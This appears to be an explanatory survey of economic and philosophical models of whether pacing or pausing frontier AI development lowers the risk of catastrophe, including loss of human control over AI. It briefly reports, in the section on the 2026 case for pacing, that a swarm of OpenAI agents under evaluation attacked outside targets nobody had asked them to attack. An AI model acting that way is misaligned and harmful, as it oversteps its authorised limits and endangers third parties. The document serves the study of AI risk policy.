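# Does delaying frontier AI lower catastrophe risk? What the quantitative models say

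## What does it mean for delay to lower catastrophe risk?

Frontier AI is the most capable artificial intelligence at a given time, and delaying it means making systems of a given capability arrive later than they otherwise would. Some researchers expect that AI well beyond today's could cause a catastrophe, meaning an irreversible disaster such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over AI. If safety researchers will know more in a year than they do now, a year's delay ought to make that outcome less likely. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have built models to test this intuition and estimate the size of the effect. The same delay sharply reduces the risk under some assumed parameter values and increases it under others.

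### The 2026 case for pacing

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement. The signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, after which capability could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said that society may need "the option to buy time" and asked for US support for an international effort to develop the tools for it. They didn't specify how long a delay should last. They called for the ability to brake, but not for a stop or pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. One signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but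 he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response.

Two months later, Amodei (2026) made a more specific claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He believes the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gave companies "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability and the companies used that time for alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). In 2023 the signatories of another open letter had asked for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 (The Indian Express, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*). Amodei thinks that pause made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of the day. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's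 agents being tested attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

People disagree about how long a delay would have to be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants a slowdown. Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He argued that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the best start is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a somewhat different reason for slowing down, saying that society needs time to "harden" around new capabilities (quoted in Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Most of the models cover research and leave out this kind of adaptation, though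 the safety measure in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) can represent either.

All of these positions depend on how much protection a month of safety work provides. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured this. Defining what to measure requires a unit for danger.

### From hazard to probability

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding it up over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe over that period is

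P = 1 − e^(−H).

In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. Multiplying 1 percent by twelve gives 12 percent, which is slightly too high because the catastrophe can happen in a later month only if it has not already happened. Conversely, a probability of 75 percent means that e^(−H) = 1/4, so H = ln 4, or about 1.386.

Halving a small cumulative hazard roughly halves the probability of catastrophe. If the hazard is 0.12, for example, the probability falls from 11 percent to just under 6. But halving a hazard of 1.386 only lowers the probability from 75 percent to 50, and a reader who expected 37.5 would think the measure had failed. A hazard rate can also exceed one. In Gan's scenario it peaks at 1.2 a month, which would mean about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within a month if the rate held steady.

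Modellers work with H because hazards from different sources can be added, unlike probabilities. Two dangers that would each produce a 50 percent risk on their own each have a cumulative hazard of 0.693. The total is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 percent risk.

A probability of catastrophe also needs a period. Almost any delay lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030, since the dangerous systems may not exist by then, but that doesn't show whether the world will be safer once they exist. Gan and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) both avoid this problem by measuring risk over a range of capability instead of a range of dates. The range starts at AI that fully automates software engineering and ends at AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. Both call the passage between these points the takeoff period. A slower takeoff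 lasts longer, and the risk in every extra month is counted. On this measure, delay lowers catastrophe risk when H is smaller for the whole delayed takeoff than for the takeoff at full speed. This assumes that the danger is over once the takeoff period ends, which is a strong assumption and one that Gan states openly.

### Danger per month and danger per step

Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, separated two ways in which danger can build up. Gan illustrates them with a mountain. A climber high on a face runs some risk of a storm every night, whether she moves or not. She also runs some risk of a fall on every stretch she climbs. The danger of the nights is a state hazard: it accrues with time spent in a risky condition. The danger of the stretches is a step hazard, which accrues with ground covered. (Some writers say "transition risk" for the second, following Toby Ord,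 as Binder notes in *a simple model of agi deployment risk* (2021).)

For AI, state hazard comes from having a system of a given capability in the world. The longer it runs, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows.

If the climber takes twice as long over the same route, she spends twice as many nights exposed to storms but climbs the same stretches. Similarly, slowing AI development increases the total state hazard because we spend more months at each level of capability. The total step hazard stays the same because the total gain in capability is the same, but that hazard is spread over more months, so it is lower in each one.

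This means that slowing development does not by itself lower the probability of catastrophe, and can raise it. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that full-speed development takes a year, with a state hazard of 0.02 a month and a step hazard of 0.3 for the whole advance. Then H is 0.24 plus 0.3, or 0.54, and the probability of catastrophe is 42 percent. If the same advance takes two years, the state hazard adds up to 0.48, so H rises to 0.78 and the probability to 54 percent.

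Safety knowledge, the accumulated results of safety research, can reverse this by scaling both hazards down. If the knowledge gained on the slower path cut both by half on average, H would be 0.39 and the probability 32 percent, below the full-speed figure. In this example, the slower path is safer than full speed only if the average cut exceeds about 31 percent.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* calculates step hazard by multiplying a hazard per unit of capability by the speed of advance. Going twice as fast therefore doubles the monthly danger for half as many months, which leaves the total unchanged. One might object that haste makes each step more dangerous, because developers who hurry skip their checks. The paper itself describes step hazard as the danger of "destabilizing transitions during rapid capability jumps", but its formula doesn't include this effect. Including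 it would require the hazard of a step to rise with speed, which would make the results more favorable to delay.

### What gets delayed, and by whom

"Pacing" can mean several things, and IFP, a Washington think tank that examined the employees' letter in 2026, complains with some reason that the term is vague. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also defines it broadly, as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a given jurisdiction.

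A pause is a period in which frontier capability does not advance. Step hazard stops during the pause. State hazard continues at the frozen level of capability, though it falls if safety research goes on, which a pause may or may not allow. The steps still lie ahead, and the pause makes them safer only through what people learn in the meantime.

In these models, a slowdown lets capability advance, but less quickly than at full speed, meaning the pace of development without any rule. That pace could be very fast if AI comes to do most AI research. IFP notes that even "paced" development might be much faster than development today.

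The last kind of delay comes between building a system and deploying it. Elon Musk seems to have this in mind. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thinks research is unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. For many of the settings he tries in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also favours building the capability quickly and then waiting briefly before full deployment. This wait gives researchers the finished system to test. It removes the part of the state hazard that comes from public use but leaves any that comes from use inside the company. The July attack, for example, came out of an internal evaluation, and The Decoder reports that one of the models involved was a pre-release model.

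The effect of a delay also depends on who delays. If one firm pauses and a competitor is a few weeks behind, the world reaches the next level of capability only a few weeks late, however long the pause lasts. This is the central concern of the employees' letter, which says that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. A pause by a whole country stops domestic competitors but not foreign ones. The AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Only a pause by everyone delays the next level of capability worldwide by the full length of the pause, and it requires agreement and verification between governments that distrust each other.

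Amodei's plan follows the same scale, from outside evaluators embedded in each firm, to coordination among democracies, to coordination with authoritarian states. The evaluators are meant to let others check that a firm is keeping its commitments, and don't slow development by themselves.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Catastrophe risk" can mean the chance of an AI catastrophe or the chance of any catastrophe, and delay could lower the first while raising the second. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, observes that a safe superintelligence (an AI far smarter than the best human minds) could protect people against other threats, so postponing it prolongs humanity's exposure to them. Asteroids and volcanoes are too rare to matter here, but McAleese uses Ord's estimates to put the combined risk from engineered pandemics and other new technologies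 at about 8 percent this century, against 10 percent for AI. Because the two figures are so close, a delay that makes AI safer could still raise the total risk.

Whether delay is worthwhile is a separate question that depends on values as well as probabilities. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence went well. Launching at once then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of annihilation is below 97 percent. To work out how long to wait, he assumes that the chance of failure falls as safety work advances. His model therefore assumes that delay lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe, and he still often recommends a short wait or none. That recommendation reflects what people now living would lose by waiting (he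 leaves future generations for later work), and it is not evidence that waiting fails to make AI safer. Gan reports catastrophe risk and the services that customers lose as separate figures, without converting one into the other.

Whether delay lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on four inputs. The first is learning, or how much each month of delay reduces the hazard of every later system. The second is the danger while waiting, since existing systems keep producing state hazard, and more capable systems produce more of it. The third is overhang, the chips and better algorithms that may accumulate unused during a pause and make development faster, or open to more competitors, once it resumes. The fourth is competition from rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates that when a follower keeps racing, some rules that make the leading developer's own systems safer raise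 the risk to the world as a whole.

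## How much does a year of waiting buy in the simplest models?

The simplest models include only the first of these inputs, learning. A single planner chooses one date on which to launch a superintelligence. Until then AI does no harm, no rival is building a system of its own, and no unused chips or algorithms accumulate. Safety research makes the launch less dangerous every year. The planner still can't wait forever, because a danger other than AI is killing people or could wipe them out. Most of the disagreement between these models comes from which non-AI danger they assume.

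### Launch risk against background risk

Damon Binder's 2021 model is the barest of them. If the planner launches at time t, the probability that the AI turns out misaligned and humanity goes extinct is

P(t) = P0·e^(−rt),

where P0 is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. A background hazard, u, covers extinction from every other cause, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. A successful launch ends that hazard too, because the aligned AI protects everyone from then on. Humanity therefore has to survive first the wait and then the launch, and the probability that it does both is

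W(t) = e^(−ut)·(1 − P0·e^(−rt)).

Waiting slightly longer reduces the launch risk at the rate rP. It also exposes humanity to the background hazard, which costs u times the chance that a launch would have succeeded, 1 − P. Waiting pays as long as rP is larger than u(1 − P), and the two are equal at

P* = u/(r + u).

Waiting lowers the total risk of extinction until the launch risk falls from P0 to P*, which takes ln(P0/P*)/r years. After that, more waiting raises the total, even though the launch itself keeps getting safer.

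Suppose that launching today carries a 20 percent risk and that the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year. Binder uses that hazard in one of his examples, along with safety progress of 10 percent a year. The rest of this table is new arithmetic using his formula, not results he published.

| Safety progress (r) | Total risk after waiting one year | Best wait | Launch risk at that point | Total risk with the best wait |
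|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 12.2% | 9 years | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 10% a year | 18.2% | 30 years | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 1% a year | 19.9% | 79 years | 9.1% | 16.0% |
| 0.01% a year | 20.1% | none | 20% | 20% |

A year of waiting can lower the total risk by almost 8 percentage points or raise it, depending on how fast researchers learn. Later years also help less than earlier ones. At a learning rate of 10 percent a year, the first year takes 1.8 points off the total risk and the twenty-first takes off less than 0.2, because little launch risk is left to remove. The best wait can be long even when waiting helps little. In the third row it is 79 years, which lowers the total risk by only four points.

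In the last row, research removes about 0.002 points of launch risk a year while the background hazard adds about 0.08 points of risk, so the planner launches at once and accepts the 20 percent launch risk. This follows from treating the background hazard as constant, which makes extinction eventually certain without a launch. A launch with even a small chance of success is then eventually better than waiting for extinction.

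### How large is the background risk?

Nobody can measure u, but 0.1 percent a year is a reasonable guess. McAleese took from Ord a risk of 8 percent for engineered pandemics and other new technologies, which is about 0.08 percent a year when spread evenly over a century. Bostrom expects the background risk to grow as powerful technologies other than AI emerge. If u were 0.5 percent a year and safety progress stayed at 10 percent, the best wait would drop from 30 years to about 14, and the planner would launch with a risk of almost 5 percent instead of 1 percent.

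The result depends heavily on which disasters are counted in u. A commenter on Bostrom's paper put the risk of nuclear annihilation and similar disasters at perhaps 1 percent a year, but thought they would set humanity back by centuries without ending it. Someone who cares only about irreversible catastrophes should leave them out. Bostrom wants to count them when considering the interests of people now alive, since a nuclear war or a collapse of order would devastate those people even if humanity later recovered. Binder's model also assumes that a successful AI removes the background danger completely. If it removed only part of the danger, the planner would give up less protection by waiting.

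The right u also differs between actors. A government that fears its own destruction in a war faces a higher hazard than humanity does, so it should be willing to launch sooner. If it puts that hazard at 1 percent a year, its stopping point is about 9 percent, compared with 1 percent for humanity as a whole. Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could increase existential risk, because it could lower the launch risk enough to tempt a selfish actor but not enough that humanity should launch.

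His conclusion also requires that something, such as an agreement, would have stopped the government while it waited. Suppose the technique cuts the risk from 12 percent to 8, and the government launches immediately. Without the technique, the government would have launched about three years later at a risk of 9 percent, so the technique lowers the risk by one percentage point unless something would have prevented that later launch.

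### Counting deaths instead of extinctions

Now let u be 2.5 percent a year, which is roughly the hazard of dying for someone with 40 years left to live. With safety progress of 10 percent a year,

P* = 0.025/(0.1 + 0.025) = 20 percent.

That exactly equals the risk of launching today, so the best wait falls from 30 years to zero. AI is as dangerous as before, and researchers learn as fast. The only difference is that the planner now counts ordinary deaths as a harm of waiting, on the assumption that superintelligence would prevent them.

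Bostrom's basic model makes this replacement. Each person faces a constant mortality hazard m0 before the launch, which he sets at 1/40 a year. If the launch succeeds, medicine reduces the hazard to m1, or 1/1,400. If it fails, everyone dies. The planner wants to maximize the average number of years that people now alive can expect to live:

L(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t)·(1 − P(t))/m1.

The first term is the years people live before the launch, and the second is the years after it, for those who survive both the wait and the launch. L is largest when the launch risk reaches

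P* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

This formula is nearly the same as Binder's, with mortality in place of background catastrophe. It subtracts m1 because people live through the year of waiting, which is worth a little. Bostrom states safety progress as a yearly percentage cut, so a cut of 10 percent a year means r = 0.105, and P* is 18.6 percent.

These are some of the best waits he reports, by the risk of launching today:

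| Yearly cut in launch risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

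(A commenter who recoded the model found a misprint in another cell of the original. With a 95 percent risk today and a cut of 1 percent a year, the best wait is about 31 years, not 14.3.)

In the column for a 50 percent risk, the best wait is zero when progress is slow, rises to more than nine years as progress gets faster, and then falls to under a year. When progress is very slow, waiting isn't worthwhile because the deaths during the wait outweigh the reduction in launch risk. When progress is very fast, a short wait removes most of the risk. The longest waits come at rates in between, where each year of research barely justifies the deaths that occur during it and many such years are needed. Faster progress also lowers the launch risk at which the planner stops waiting. By the formula above, that risk is about 1 percent if research cuts the risk by 90 percent a year, and 69 percent if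 research cuts it by only 1 percent a year.

In the cell for a 20 percent risk and a 10 percent cut, a year's delay lowers the launch risk by 2 points. But 2.5 percent of the population die during that year, and they would have had an 80 percent chance of benefiting from a successful launch, so the delay also causes a loss of 2 points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best wait is a few months.

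A planner who counts only the living would eventually launch, although one commenter suspected that redoing the calculation each year would always favor waiting. By next year the launch risk has fallen while P* has stayed the same, so the remaining wait is a year shorter.

Waiting still makes AI safer in every cell of the table, including those marked "none". In the case just described, the launch risk is 18.6 percent at the recommended date, 7 percent after ten years, and under 1 percent after thirty.

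### What moves Bostrom's answer

The model probably overstates the loss from waiting in the first years. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8 percent of the world's population. The model uses 2.5 percent. Its constant hazard of 1/40 gives the right average number of years left but places many deaths too early, because most people now alive are young and will die decades from now. At 0.8 percent, the first year of waiting in the example above would lose about 0.6 points and still gain 2. The planner should then wait considerably longer than eight months, though not for decades, because the people counted are all getting older and their mortality rises.

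By the same logic, older people should want an earlier launch than younger people. If the risk falls by 10 percent each year, the formula implies that someone with ten years left should accept a launch risk of 48 percent, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it reaches 13 percent. Bostrom concludes more generally that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many welfare economists do, would make the best launch date earlier.

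The length of life after a successful launch makes little difference once it is long. Replacing 1,400 years with an unlimited lifespan raises the stopping point only from 18.6 percent to 19.2 percent. But if superintelligence added just 20 years to the 40 people already have, the stopping point would be about 6 percent and the best wait about 11 years. Progress in ordinary medicine would have a similar effect, by making waiting less harmful. Bostrom suggests that a 90 percent drop in the rate of age-related decline within five years might justify waiting 50 years to launch. Another commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he agrees that it would change the answer a great deal.

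Discounting changes it too. Bostrom considers a planner who simply cares less about years further in the future, at a rate ρ (rho), so that the stopping point becomes

P* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + r).

A higher discount rate ρ makes P* smaller and the wait longer. It takes away much of the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add, because they are mostly far away, but little of the value of the decades that people would lose in a failed launch. With ρ at 3 percent a year, the wait of 8.1 months in the table becomes 2.6 years. At a 50 percent risk, the result changes from an immediate launch to a wait of 29 years if the risk falls by 1 percent a year, and to never launching if there is no safety progress. Discounting hardly matters when safety improves quickly. If a 50 percent risk falls by 50 percent a year, the wait is still 3.9 years.

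The effect can reverse if life after the launch is much better as well as longer, because an impatient planner then wants the better life to begin soon. If life after the launch is twice as good, a planner with the same 3 percent discount rate again launches immediately instead of waiting 2.6 years.

Bostrom also models a planner who is averse to gambling with lifespans, valuing an extra decade more in a short life than in a very long one. This planner waits somewhat longer but still takes large risks. If research cuts the launch risk by 10 percent a year and the starting risk is 50 percent or more, the planner launches when the risk is still about 21 percent.

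### The dispute over whose interests count

These results depend on counting only people now alive, and that restriction drew the sharpest criticism. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom combines it with too narrow a view of what those people want. The calculation counts more and better years for themselves but leaves out many people's wishes for their children to be happy or for the world not to end. Kulveit also expected people to quote the result as a vague argument for acceleration, whatever its caveats.

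Another commenter thought the ethical assumption settled the answer in advance. If only the living count and only AI can make them nearly immortal, they should gamble almost everything on AI. By the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality, and if they had, we would probably not be here.

Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider this standpoint correct and wouldn't adopt it all things considered. He sees it as one component of a more complex view, and thinks complicated ethical questions are easier to handle if their components are worked out separately. (In a 2003 paper he took the opposite standpoint, counting all possible future people, and showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk.) He answered the point about children by saying that people also care about their parents, who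 would gain from an earlier launch, so concern for family might roughly cancel out. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of how to minimize existential risk, which he had set aside.

That concession matters a lot to anyone interested in the probability of catastrophe. Bostrom defended his choice partly on the grounds that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. That is probably true, but as his critic replied, caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. One defender of his approach cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked directly did not find extinction uniquely bad. Still, giving future generations even a modest weight leads to a very different date.

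The commenter who found the misprint tested this by supposing that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy to benefit everyone who might live later. With a 20 percent risk and a 10 percent yearly cut in that risk, the launch moves from eight months to 11 years from now. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the launch risk, by the model's formula, falls from 18.6 percent to about 6 percent. Every date in Bostrom's table became at least four years later. The commenter admitted that the method is crude, because it fixes the size of the sacrifice without any estimate of what future lives are worth. But it shows that the short waits come from giving future people no weight.

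The same difficulty appears in a footnote, where Bostrom notes that his probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies at the launch. A 20 percent chance that everyone dies then lowers life expectancy no more than the certain death of 20 percent of the population. But the two differ greatly for humanity's survival, because the survivors in the second case can have descendants. When the commenter raised this against the 97 percent threshold for launching at once, Bostrom answered that he never meant to call such a risk acceptable, since the figure leaves out, among other things, how the gains and losses are distributed.

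### A model in which waiting teaches nothing

The economist Charles Jones puts the danger somewhere else entirely. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that a journal published the next year as Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue with rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In his simple model, AI makes the economy grow at a rate g for as long as it runs, and in each of those years it has a constant chance δ (delta) of ending human existence. The planner decides how many years, T, to run it. The probability of catastrophe is

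1 − e^(−δT).

The model includes no background hazard and no safety research. Delaying the start by a year changes neither δ nor T, so it does not reduce the risk. The risk falls only if people use AI for a shorter time.

How long to run AI depends on how much people value their lives relative to their incomes. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States today is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, because each additional purchase adds less to their well-being. Running AI for another year is worthwhile until the ratio reaches g/δ, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of catastrophe. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, the planner should switch the AI off when the ratio has risen from 6 to 10.

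If the ratio rises slowly (log utility), the planner runs AI for 40 years, consumption grows 55-fold, and humanity faces a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each extra dollar loses its value faster, with risk aversion at 2 instead of 1, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly danger is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ is only 5, below today's ratio of 6, so the planner never switches the AI on. Jones says he made up the values of 1 and 2 percent. The range is a useful warning, because no one knows the yearly danger to within a factor of two.

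Jones finds an important exception to the cautious results. If AI also lowers mortality, people should accept a much larger risk, because longer lives don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. The same consideration produces Bostrom's early launches. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) gives an example from Jones in which an AI that brings unlimited wealth and doubles a life expectancy of 100 years is worth deploying up to a 25 percent risk of extinction.

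Jones assumes that the economy doesn't grow without AI. Houlden lets it grow by 2 percent a year and spreads the danger over the years of use, which shortens the longest run from about 37 years to 15. There is less reason to gamble on AI when the economy grows without it. (Houlden starts from 37 years rather than Jones's 40 because he uses a slightly different measure of risk aversion.)

Houlden then models a pause that makes AI safer. He assumes that six months of research cuts the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, and that AI drives growth of 30 percent a year. The pause raises welfare only if extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the planner discounts the future very little or the pause achieves the larger cut. In the best case, the value of the future rises by 3.27 percent. Where these conditions aren't met, it falls, in some cases by around 0.4 percent,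 because the pause postpones the growth.

He also calculates the best length for a pause, assuming that the yearly danger falls exponentially while it lasts. At a rate of 10 percent a year, a five-year pause lowers the danger from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, and a thirteen-year pause lowers it to 0.27 percent. He first found that pausing was worthwhile only if safety improved quite fast. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code. In the corrected version, pausing is best in some settings, so the original finding deserves little weight.

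Houlden notes that after a pause the planner always runs AI for longer, because each year is safer. The extra years can undo the gain. In the log case of Jones's model, if a pause cut the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent and AI still ran for 40 years, the total risk would fall from 33 percent to 30 percent. But g/δ rises from 10 to about 11, so the planner runs AI for 51 years, and the total risk rises to 37 percent. (These figures and the next ones are new calculations from Jones's formula.) With risk aversion at 2, the same cut raises the total risk from 4.4 percent to 4.8 percent. Even the cut to 0.27 percent, which takes thirteen years, leaves the total at about 4.5 percent.

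In each case, the planner uses the added safety to get more growth and is better off. The chance of catastrophe is no lower, and it would fall only if something other than this calculation limited how long people used the AI.

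## What if danger accrues while everyone waits?

In the launch models, AI does no harm until the planner launches it. Real developers deploy one system while they build the next, so delaying the next system also prolongs exposure to any danger from the current one.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that halting technological progress can be more dangerous than continuing it. They note that earlier work on this trade-off treats stagnation as perfectly safe. Jones, for example, lets society switch AI off and carry on without danger. But if a risky technology already exists, further progress can reduce the risk, because it brings protective technologies sooner and because richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. They conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is "typically positive and may easily be high."

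### Crossing the dangerous stretch faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in an earlier version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a model that contains little besides the hazard itself. The overall level of technology, A, rises over time, and the hazard rate δ(A) depends only on that level. A given level can include dangers, such as the ability to engineer pathogens, and protections, such as vaccines. Technology passes through each level once, so the cumulative hazard can be added up over levels instead of years:

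H = ∫ δ(A)/speed dA,

where speed is the rise in A per year. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at every level, which halves H.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that the world must pass through a range of technology in which the hazard is 0.5 percent a year, after which it is safe. If this takes 40 years, the cumulative hazard H is 0.2 and the probability of catastrophe is 18 percent. At half the speed, it takes 80 years and the probability rises to 33 percent.

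If the worst part of the range is still ahead, accelerating raises next year's hazard, so it might look reckless to people living at the time. It still lowers the total hazard, because the world also leaves the range sooner.

This argument works only if the hazard eventually falls toward zero. If it never does, the cumulative hazard H grows without limit and a catastrophe is certain at any speed. If the hazard falls fast enough for H to be finite, going faster reduces H. In this model, slowing down therefore never improves the chance of long-run survival, and stopping forever reduces that chance to zero because the hazard then never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine repeatedly returning the world to its state in 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century each time, and after enough repetitions one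 of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

This argument concerns whether a catastrophe ever happens, not when. A society that stagnates at a very low hazard is certain to end eventually, but it might last for an extremely long time first. The two economists acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilization's life expectancy in such cases. Someone who cares mainly about the next century could reasonably prefer the slower path.

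### Why would the danger fall?

Many people who worry about existential risk believe that humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils". The philosopher David Thorstad has pointed out that they mostly assert this without a strong defense. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to believe it.

In their second model, new technology always makes the world more dangerous, but a planner can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. A poor society adopts risky technologies as they arrive because it needs the extra consumption. A rich society gains little from consuming more and has more to lose, so it spends heavily on safety. The danger rises at first and later falls, as pollution does in some accounts of economic development. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the planner's risk aversion, the same measure that strongly affected Jones's results,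 is above 1.

They illustrate this with a risk aversion of 1.5 and a present hazard of about 0.1 percent a year, which starts to fall in roughly 25 years. The probability of long-run survival is then about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise that probability by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a one-year standstill would lower it by less than 0.1 points if technology then resumed its old path. Faster progress therefore improves the odds of survival in this example, but the effect is tiny compared with that of a year of useful safety research in Binder's model.

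The planner in this model also responds sensibly to danger and spends more on safety now if the economy is expected to grow faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can increase risk if policy fails badly enough.

### Danger from progress itself

The analysis so far includes only state hazard. The two economists also consider step hazard, treating each new technology as an experiment with unknown consequences.

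If step hazard is proportional to speed, going faster doesn't change its total. Only abandoning the later experiments forever, rather than postponing them, would avoid their risks. The choice of speed then depends on state hazard, and going faster still reduces its total.

The conclusion changes if step hazard rises more than in proportion to speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in the latest version of the paper, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that the safest growth rate may then be finite but remains above zero as long as there is any state hazard.

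That conclusion is fairly weak for the debate about pacing AI, because it shows only that a permanent halt isn't the safest policy in their model. We can't tell from it whether AI development today is slower or faster than the safest rate, and if it is faster, some slowdown would reduce the risk.

The basic result also applies only when every technology that affects the danger speeds up or slows down together, so it doesn't cover delaying frontier AI while other research continues. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that promoting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well do more for safety than changing the speed of all technology.

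They give an example in which faster progress is disastrous. Suppose the hazard is A multiplied by a factor x, which represents safety measures that improve with time regardless of other technological progress. Let x fall as 1/(1 + t)², and let A grow as the square root of 1 + t. H is then 2, and the chance of long-run survival is about 14 percent. If A instead grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the safety measures improve too slowly to offset it, so H is infinite and long-run survival is impossible. The exponents are chosen here for illustration.

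Much of the disagreement about delay is about where protection comes from. Waiting postpones protection if it comes mainly from advancing technology, but allows it to catch up if it comes from research that can continue while frontier capability stands still.

### A takeoff model with safety knowledge

Gan builds the second possibility into a model of the takeoff period. A lab divides its compute, the chips and data centers that run AI, among capability research, safety research and customers. Capability, F, goes from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. It rises at

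speed = φ(F)·√(xK).

K is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share it gives to capability research. Because of the square root, quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research. The function φ(F) represents how much AI helps with AI research. With the same compute, research goes ten times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the start.

The lab also accumulates safety knowledge, S, which starts at zero. The hazard rate is

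[h(F) + k(F)·speed]·e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the monthly state hazard of having a system of capability F, before any protection, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Knowledge reduces both hazards by the same proportion. Adding 0.693 to S halves the hazard at any given capability and speed, and the protection carries over to every later system. A lab that stops increasing capability can therefore keep making its present and future systems safer.

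The main inputs come from the AI Futures Project and assume that, at full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, defined here as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. These numbers, which recent single-author preprints use, are judgments rather than estimates. The AI Futures Project offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

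Other judgments differ a lot. In forecasts from the AI Futures Project's model, the median takeoff lasts 9 to 18 months, but the slowest tenth of outcomes take at least 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecast. For the probability of catastrophe, Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers, whose medians were 5 to 10 percent.

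Gan set the cumulative hazard so that, at full speed, half is state hazard and half is step hazard, and three quarters of the total comes in the upper half of the capability range. The lab gives half its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and the rest to customers. Its progress starts slow and becomes very fast, because compute keeps growing and AI contributes more to the research. The lab doesn't reach the middle of the capability range until month 15.1, so three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months.

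When safety research gets the usual 5 percent of compute, a month of it adds 0.0861 to S, which lowers every later hazard by 8.3 percent. Gan chose this figure to match another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, about how far regulation could reduce the risk.

### What a month's pause is worth

Suppose the lab pauses briefly and then resumes the path it would have followed, with the same speed and safety effort at each level of capability. (A lab whose compute grew during the pause could restart faster, which would change the result.) Three quantities then determine whether the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe:

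- m is the safety knowledge that the lab gains per month of pausing.
- A is now the cumulative hazard still ahead on the path, no longer the level of technology.
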